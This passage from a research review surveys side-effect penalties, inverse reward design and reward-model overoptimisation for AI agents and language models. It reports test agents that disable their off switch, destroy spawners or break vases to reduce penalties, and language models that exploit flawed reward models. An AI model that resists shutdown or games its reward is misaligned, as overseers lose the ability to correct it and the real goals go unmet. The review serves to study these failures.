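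Using the starting state as the baseline for a side-effect penalty can give the agent a reason to stop other people from doing what they want. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the diner has eaten, no action can bring the sushi back, so the agent is penalized because the starting state is out of reach. With this baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt.

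The second baseline, **inaction from the start**, is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The diner would have eaten anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But in another test, the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a change for as long as it stays intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. A dispatcher with this baseline would have a reason to deliver a parcel, scan it and then take it away.

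The third baseline, **inaction for one step**, is the world as it would be if the agent had followed its own plan until now and skipped only its latest action. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. An agent using this baseline with relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

Comparing the world with the baseline only one step after the agent acts misses delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, once from the current state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

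The one-step baseline also depends on inaction being safe. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing for a moment will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a baseline for each task.

These results show which incentives each baseline creates, but they overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. As in the tests of regularisation, the researchers used the true objective to choose the weight β, trying eight values for each world and penalty.

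### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure side effects by the goals an agent can still achieve, rather than the states it can still reach. They reason that breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything, including what the owner really wanted. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably still be able to pursue the right one once the designer corrects the reward.

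**Attainable utility preservation** (AUP) works as follows:

1. The designer generates a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random.
2. For each one, the agent learns Q(action), the total it could earn from then on if it took that action and afterwards did its best to maximise that auxiliary reward.
3. For each action, the agent adds up the absolute differences between Q(action) and Q(doing nothing).
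4. It divides this sum by the total of Q(doing nothing), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.
5. It subtracts λ times the result from the task reward, where λ is a weight like β.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown, because doing so leaves the agent more able to pursue every goal than doing nothing would.

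The table shows results from five gridworlds. In each, the agent has to avoid a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. All AUP versions use the one-step baseline unless the table gives another.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
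|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

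The failure in the last row comes from looking only one step ahead. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and waiting one step to disable it is worth 249. The one-step comparison therefore measures a change of only 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than shutting down. The full version of AUP simulates several steps of inaction and measures the whole difference.

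Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the one-step baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If so, the table is mainly evidence for those two choices and provides little evidence on whether it is better to preserve goals than states. However, counting gains discourages an agent from making improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the one-step baseline but penalises only harmful changes, a choice that failed the off-switch test here.

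Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. This supports the idea that an agent's ability to reach one goal is usually correlated with its ability to reach others, at least in a world of a few dozen states.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life. In that game, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Disturbing one cell can therefore destroy a large pattern many steps later. An agent moves through this world and earns points for growing cells in marked squares or removing red cells. It gets no points for green patterns. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

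Wainwright and Eckersley gave some agents a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows agents' results on the task of removing red cells, averaged over 100 levels. Half of the table covers levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. Damage is a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Penalty weight | Still levels: task done | Still levels: green damage | Spawner levels: task done | Spawner levels: green damage | Spawner levels: yellow damage |
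|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 27% | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 21% | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 19% | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

In the still levels, a higher weight meant less damage and less work done. In the spawner levels, the penalty made the agent destroy the spawners, since every new yellow cell was a change from the starting state. This is the sushi problem again, in a world that nobody designed to produce it. (Random variation alone accounts for yellow damage of about 10%.)

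Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into one number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, so nobody had chosen the reward to protect green patterns. The agent spent another million steps learning to pursue it, and then trained on the task with the penalty.

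| Task | Points compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, few green patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Growing cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Growing cells, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The starting-state penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP in some of the still tasks, but the agent earned fewer points. In tasks with spawners, it usually earned none. AUP gives only a small penalty for changes the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate and putting it back, so the agent is freer to work.

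These results are encouraging, but they vary. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although even the worst AUP settings caused fewer than training without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards unexpectedly worked less well than using one, so the theory behind the method doesn't fully explain its success. The penalty also shapes only the behavior the agent ends up learning, so the agent may still do serious damage during training.

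Other researchers have changed what the penalty protects or how the agent learns it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to complete tasks it might receive later. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that can serve several tasks, and tests the result on levels not used in training.

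### Is the penalty just another proxy?

An impact penalty replaces a list of attributes with a measure of change and a weight. A critic can object that the measure and the weight are also proxies, and that the designer has moved the problem without solving it.

The experiments support much of this. An agent can reduce its penalty by doing harm, as it did with the sushi, the vase and the spawners. Setting the penalty weight, λ, too high can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In the 2019 gridworlds, the reward for reaching the goal was 1, but doing so ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty was therefore λ, the net reward was 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 finished the task. In SafeLife, AUP agents became more cautious when the researchers raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights the agents stopped moving. Penalties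 for specific forbidden actions have the same weakness. In *RLVP* (2026), task success fell to zero in every run that trained on such a penalty with no reward for the outcome.

The measure can also miss what people care about. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues criticize earlier methods for protecting the agent's own ability to complete tasks, and argue that designers must count effects on others explicitly. For example, however many people the night vans wake, the dispatcher can do everything the next morning that it could do before, so a penalty on lost options would add almost nothing for the noise.

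Turner and colleagues reply that an agent with too high a weight does nothing, which is easy to see and usually harmless, so the designer can start high and lower the weight until the agent becomes useful. The designer gets no such warning when the function leaves out an attribute. The SafeLife experiments with AUP offer some further support, because the researchers tuned their settings on one task and then used them on the other three. A designer who had listed side effects by hand would have had to write a new list for each task.

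Whether this reply works depends on the baseline. With the starting-state penalty in SafeLife's spawner levels, the agent does nothing at a weight of 1.5. When the designer lowers the weight to 1.0, the agent begins to work but also destroys nearly all the yellow patterns. Starting with a high weight is also dangerous wherever doing nothing is dangerous, as on the winding road.

A newer approach adjusts the weight based on observed outcomes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight of an AUP-style penalty after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones. They prove that this holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target if a high enough weight always leads to a safe fallback action. The designer then chooses a tolerable rate of harm, which is easier to discuss than λ. But someone still has to recognise and report bad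 outcomes, so the dispatcher's weight would never rise if no one reported the noise.

The objection is therefore correct that a penalty needs testing like any other part of the utility function, but penalties can still help. One crude measure reduced damage that its designers had not described to the agent. A penalty doesn't specify which changes people mind, so the remaining remedies try to learn this from people.

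### Reading preferences from the state of the world

A room that people live in contains evidence of what they want. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a method for using this kind of evidence in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

The method considers possible reward functions for a person who was in the room before the robot arrived. For each one, it simulates how the person would have acted and calculates how likely those actions were to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then chooses the reward function that makes the room's present state most likely, and adds it to the reward the designer specified.

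Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all trips across the room. After ten trips, the chance of finding it intact would be about one in a thousand. Someone who did care would almost always leave it intact. An unbroken vase is therefore strong evidence that Alice cares, even though she never mentioned it.

The researchers compared this method with relative reachability measured from inaction. Under both methods, the robot avoided the vase and left a moving toy train alone, but the methods differed when the train needed a new battery. With the new method, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, because it was running and one battery was missing from the room, so the robot replaced the battery. Relative reachability treated using up a battery as damage, so when the specified reward didn't mention the train, the robot let it stop.

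The method fails when Alice's habits give no evidence of what she values. In one test, a vase stood where she never walks, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot avoided this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes it then considered for her would have passed the vase. People also depend on things they never arranged, such as oxygen in the air, and their actions would not show that they value them.

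The method can also infer too much. In one test, the robot saw apples in a basket and began picking more without any instruction. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might do an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it. The designer also has to choose a weight for combining the two rewards, so the earlier objection still applies.

These tests took place in gridworlds whose rules and relevant features the robot already knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced this knowledge with learned models and moved to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The system could reproduce a specific skill from a single state produced by an expert policy. This shows that the idea can work in a more complex world, though copying a skill is a different problem from avoiding damage.

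### Learning side effects within an agreed loss

A more direct approach is to let people report side effects once the system is in use. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposes a system that learns a penalty from these reports, then reduces side effects as much as it can without exceeding an agreed loss on its main task. The paper calls this permitted loss **slack**.

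*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), by the same researchers, gives a fuller account. In its example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly, and dirties a rug on the way because its model doesn't include rugs. The robot gathers feedback, learns to predict which actions cause damage, including in places where it has had no feedback, and makes a new plan. It ranks speed and avoiding damage instead of adding them into one score, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a clean rug is worth. The owner only has to decide how much longer the job may take, and might accept some dirt if avoiding the rug made the job take ten times as long.

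The parcel company could use the same method. The night plan scored 0.86 and the back roads 0.64. The dispatcher learns from residents' complaints that the night plan is noisy. With a slack of 0.2, it may use only plans that score at least 0.66, so it has to keep the night plan. With a slack of 0.25, the minimum score falls to 0.61, and the dispatcher can switch to the back roads.

Slack limits the loss on the main task but not the harm. If every plan within the limit injures someone, the system still chooses one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects. For those, they would redesign the model and test it thoroughly before redeploying it.

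The method also relies on the function to score the main task correctly. If the dispatcher can still scan every parcel at the depot, the best score is 1.00, and a slack of 0.25 excludes every plan that scores below 0.75. Only the night plan and the fake scans remain, and the dispatcher chooses the fake scans because they make no noise.

People can give the system feedback by approving or rejecting single actions, correcting a mistake, or demonstrating the whole task. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that their approach reduced side effects in tests, but that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases into what the system identified. Detailed feedback also takes more effort to give. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot chooses which kind to request based on how much new information about side effects each would provide.

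Together, several systems can also cause harm that none would cause alone, as when twenty vans use one quiet street. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, extended slack to groups of agents. In two test domains, agents avoided side effects better when they coordinated.

Researchers have tested slack outside simulation at least once. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a robot in a real household with three ranked objectives: to monitor something, to avoid a region and to reach a goal. With no slack, the robot prioritized monitoring and incurred a penalty for entering the region. With some slack, it steered around the region on its way to the goal. The researchers had already written down all three objectives, so the demonstration tested the ranking and not the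 discovery of an unlisted side effect.

People can also prevent damage by changing the robot's surroundings. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), the robot shares examples of the paths it plans to take. A person then looks for a small change, such as moving the rug, that prevents the damage without hindering the task. The robot doesn't have to learn anything about rugs, and the change can prevent side effects that were unavoidable in the original room. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that people in user studies were generally willing to make such minor changes. The method works for owners who control the room, but not for residents along a delivery route, who can't rearrange the street.

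## Experiments on situations the designer did not foresee

Residents can complain about a noisy delivery round because the noise recurs every night, but the company gets no similar warning that its utility function handles snow badly. The first time it snows, the dispatcher keeps the vans in the garage because the function's designer never considered delays of more than an hour. A function can also become wrong without any unusual event, as when the survival estimates in an organ allocation score go out of date.

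Trained reward models have a related problem. These neural networks learn the scoring rule from examples of what people prefer, and they may give a high score to a bad input unlike any of those examples.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on game levels where the goal was always at the end. When the goal was in the middle of a level, the agent ran past it and kept going right. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal, but during training, always going right earned as much as seeking the goal. A better utility function would not fix this, though more varied training levels might.

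### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises grass. When the robot encounters lava instead, her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it.

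Their method treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted in the environment she had in mind, and not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. It works as follows:

1. The system starts with a set of possible true rewards and a prior probability for each.
2. For each candidate, it calculates V, the true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following Alice's written reward.
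3. It assumes that Alice is a good but imperfect designer, who is more likely to write a reward when V is high.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given what Alice wrote.
5. It plans a route that does well even if one of the less favourable candidates is correct.

The formula for the third step is

P(written reward | true reward) = exp(β × V) / Z

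A higher β means a more reliable designer. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards Alice could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the training map has a five-step route across a patch of grass and a seven-step route on dirt. Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt. The true penalty for crossing the grass is either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. If β is 1 and half the rewards she could have written lead to each route, she would choose one that leads to the dirt with probability 12% if the grass penalty is 0 and 88% if it is 4. The posterior probability that the grass penalty is 4 is therefore 88%.

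The training map has no lava, so Alice's reward provides no evidence about lava's value. If the prior gives equal chances to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, so does the posterior. Once deployed, the robot can take four steps through one patch of lava or make an eight-step detour.

| Value of lava | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
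| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava because averaging discards the uncertainty, while one that compares worst cases takes the detour.

The method could also get the vans sent out in snow. On dry days, a utility function whose delay score stops at zero after an hour leads to the same plans as one whose delay score keeps falling, so those plans don't show which function the owner wants. In the snow, the motorway plan runs 70 minutes late and scores 0.04 under the first function and −0.06 under the second. Keeping the parcels in the depot for a day scores 0.40 and −13.4. The method chooses the motorway because its lower score is better than the depot's. This works only if someone has included the second function among the candidates.

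#### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of the test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In one version, the robot had a lava detector that had never been triggered in training. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed.

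The harder versions had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to these measurements, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, and the lava was then scored as one.

The results also depend on whether the robot plans for the worst case separately at each step or once for the whole route. In an appendix, *Inverse Reward Design* reports that the step-by-step version was more reliable. The robot works with a limited sample of candidate rewards, and a single candidate is unlikely to be the worst one for every type of terrain.

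Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Moving the zero on a reward scale doesn't change which route has the highest average reward, but it can change which route has the best worst case. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the average of what the robot encountered in training worked best. They picked the best planner before running the main experiment, so the results show the method in a favourable light.

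#### The cost of caution

A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid like lava. In the table above, the detour saves 6 if the lava is harmful but loses 14 if it is valuable. A robot that uses its starting state as the reference point and is very unsure about its reward tries to stay where it is. That is safe in Lavaland, but a dispatcher that behaved this way would leave the vans in the garage.

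The method also requires the candidate rewards to include one close to the true reward. The researchers considered only rewards that are weighted sums of the robot's measurements. They assumed a simple model of how designers make mistakes and did not test it on real designers.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

Asking the designer more questions can reduce the need for caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the omission hasn't yet made the program pick the wrong one. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

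Plain inverse reward design can't determine what Alice thinks of overnight flights, because her reward shows only which flight she likes best. Mindermann and colleagues ask her to choose between two deliberately incomplete rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight, even though neither flight is her favourite.

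They tested the method with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions about flights or a small navigation world. When each question offered a small set of rewards to choose from, as few as five answers led to better decisions in new environments than plain inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the most informative questions helped further. But all the questions concern one training environment, so the answers can't show what Alice thinks about anything that isn't in it.

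Liampas therefore has the system keep asking questions after it is in use. The system collects the environments it meets into batches and asks a person which of several rewards works best in each. It plans cautiously until it has the answers. In gridworld tests, Liampas found that the system adapted quickly to features it had never met. The method needs a person who keeps answering, and the system must rely on cautious planning alone when it first meets each new feature.

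#### One reward for each environment

A designer who tunes a single reward for many environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment. The parcel company could write one for dry weekdays, one for snow and one for the December rush. The system treats each written reward as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies their likelihoods to get a single posterior.

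Ratner and colleagues compared the two approaches with 30 people in a gridworld and 60 people who programmed a simulated robot arm to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across both tasks, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour) in new environments. People also found it easier.

Further gridworld studies showed when the method helps most. With five relevant features, it had a clear advantage when each environment contained three or four of them. When each contained only two, the trade-offs were easy with or without the method, and when each contained all five, writing a reward for one environment was about as hard as writing one for all of them. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in every case.

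All the participants saw the correct path and had to find a reward that produced it. Real designers often have to work out what they want as well. They also have to choose the environments, and dividing up the work doesn't help with an environment they leave out.

#### Searching for environments that expose errors

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system choose the environments in which the designer tests the reward. The system estimates the true reward from the rewards written so far, then looks for the environment where a revision from the designer would most reduce its uncertainty. The designer watches how the system behaves there under the current reward and revises the reward.

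They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads, which look difficult, were less useful probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the problems they cause. The method also found a road with only two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

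He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Rewards written with the method led the car to break the fewest of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The method also found near misses that broke none of the rules but the experts rated as bad driving.

The designer doesn't need to guess which environments will cause trouble, but the system can search only the range of environments it is given. For example, it will never propose a snowy road if the simulator doesn't include snow. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the range covers everything the car will meet in use.

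#### Judging imagined outcomes

Running a system in many environments can be slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that produces a reward function without running the system.

First, two language models hold a structured conversation, with one playing a person affected by the decision and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few attributes and a plausible range for each, based on a description of the task and the available measurements. For pandemic rules, the attributes might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown.

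The program then generates outcomes by drawing a random value for each attribute from its range. It asks a person or a language model to compare pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two attributes, and learns the weights from the answers. It chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still plausible. Some generated outcomes could never happen, but the answers about them can still be informative, and the comparisons cover combinations of values that no test run has produced.

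Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly, and gave both methods the same description of the goals. The score measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matches the true reward's ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). These are the results for insulin, averaged over three repeats.

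| Description of the goals | True reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Mainly health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Realistic | Cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Very detailed | Mainly health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Very detailed | Cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The more detailed description did not help the language model write a better health reward. EARS did not beat direct writing in every case, and it did worse on one of the traffic rewards with the realistic description.

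A language model judged the outcomes in these tests, so the tests don't show whether people can sensibly judge outcomes that might be impossible. In a separate test with simulated preferences, EARS generally needed no more answers than methods that learn from real runs. But the researchers had fitted the function that supplied those preferences to the same 500 runs they used for scoring, which may have helped EARS.

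They also didn't train a system on the learned rewards. The 500 runs came from a system learning from the true reward, so they may not include the strange behaviour that a system might discover while maximising a flawed reward.

### How optimisation creates unfamiliar inputs

Snow and lava come from outside the system, but optimisation can produce unfamiliar inputs without any change in the world. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. If the model gives two answers scores of a and b, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

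1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This moves it away from the kinds of answers people compared and towards answers whose scores are too high.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose it scores 999 answers correctly, the best of which is worth 1, but gives a score of 2 to the remaining answer, which is worth −1. Its average error over the thousand answers is only 0.003, but an optimiser picks the bad answer, which is worth 2 less than the best one.

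Theory gives some support for caution here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a system trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of behaviour.

Researchers often test a learned reward on the system that trained alongside it. This can hide the reward's flaws, because that system's behaviour helped shape the training data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) showed in small worlds and simulated control tasks that such a reward may fail to train a new system from scratch.

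#### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation gets stronger. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised against the proxies.

In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised and original behaviour. For best-of-n, this divergence is log(n) − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold reward followed

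Gain = d × (a − b × d)

For reinforcement learning, the formula was

Gain = d × (a − b × log(d))

Each formula has its own constants a and b, which depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

The table applies the best-of-n formula to an imaginary proxy that works best at n = 32.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence | Gain, as a share of the peak |
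|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 71% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0% |

With 60,000 answers to choose from, the one the proxy scores highest is no better than an answer picked at random. The gain from selecting by proxy score always disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

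The fall must have come from proxy errors other than simple noise, such as rare but very large ones. If the true reward and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true reward on average.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. Regularisation towards the original behaviour only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

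#### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. If K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given question, then

Gain ≤ s × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

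M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those, and the best of a set of normal draws improves very slowly as the set grows. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log(M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log(M) without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the best gain grows slowly with M.

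If the gain is proportional to the square root of log(M), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%, so a developer can't expect to collect enough comparisons to make unlimited optimisation safe. However, the theory treats every answer as unrelated to the others, whereas a real reward model can learn something about one answer from another. Both this study and Gao's used a gold model in place of people, so neither measures the gold model's own errors.

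*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also analyses selection among a model's answers. It presents a proof that reward hacking is inevitable in this setting and a method, HedgeTune, for choosing how strongly to select, so that a developer can use an imperfect proxy without over-optimising it.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A developer can try to detect which scores are unreliable instead of optimising less everywhere. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If their scores for an answer differ substantially, those scores are probably less reliable.

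| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Strange | 5.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.3 | −1.0 |

The strange answer has the higher average score, but developers who rank answers by their lowest score will choose the familiar one. They can also subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Both rules are forms of worst-case planning over the candidate rewards in the ensemble.

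The rule fails when all the models make the same mistake. If all three overrate long answers, they will agree on a high score for a long, useless one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier tests and finds that ensembles hold up better under optimisation when their members differ in pretraining, the first stage of training, and not only in later fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because the members still shared some failures. The review also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Their models all came from the same pretrained model, which may be part of the reason.

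*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- several small scoring networks on top of one language model
- several lightly modified copies of a language model
- one model that runs repeatedly with random parts switched off
- a Bayesian method that estimates how uncertain the final layer's weights are

The researchers trained each method on people's or models' preferences and tested it on a separate collection of comparisons. They rewarded a method for being confident when right and penalised it for being confident when wrong. None of the four methods was consistently the best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

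The researchers never optimised a language model against these estimates, so the tests don't show whether the estimates prevent reward hacking. An estimate may work on ordinary comparisons but fail on the strange answers that optimisation produces.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that gives a distribution of possible scores for each answer. The developer can calculate a single adjusted score from that distribution and use it in ordinary training. One principle then replaces the separate rules for combining an ensemble, but the adjustment can only be as good as the distribution. If the distribution for an unfamiliar answer is narrow and centered on the wrong score, the correction will be too small.

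### Who has to notice that a situation is new

Some of these remedies work only if the designer thinks of the new situation in advance. Others rely on the system to detect the situation, so they depend on what the system can measure.

| Remedy | Must the designer foresee the situation? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design with cautious planning | No | Measurements that differ in the new situation, and a suitable candidate reward |
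| Choosing between rewards in a training environment | Yes | The new feature must appear in that environment |
| Writing a reward for each environment | Yes | Someone must include the situation |
| Searching for revealing environments | Only in outline | The search range must contain the situation |
| Asking questions during use | No | A person to answer, and safe behaviour until then |
| Comparing imagined outcomes | Partly | An attribute that captures what matters |
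| Ensembles and uncertainty penalties | No | Models that disagree when they are wrong |

If a dispatcher records only delay and fuel, none of the automatic methods can detect that icy roads are dangerous. Two plans with the same delay and fuel have identical records, even if the vans are much more likely to crash under one of them. Someone first has to add a measurement that changes with the ice, such as road temperature, but they don't need to know in advance how much weight to give it.

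Keeping a system close to its past behaviour keeps it near the examples used to train its reward. This helps when optimisation creates the unfamiliar inputs, but not when they come from something outside the system's control, such as the weather.

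## Audits of the reward functions engineers write

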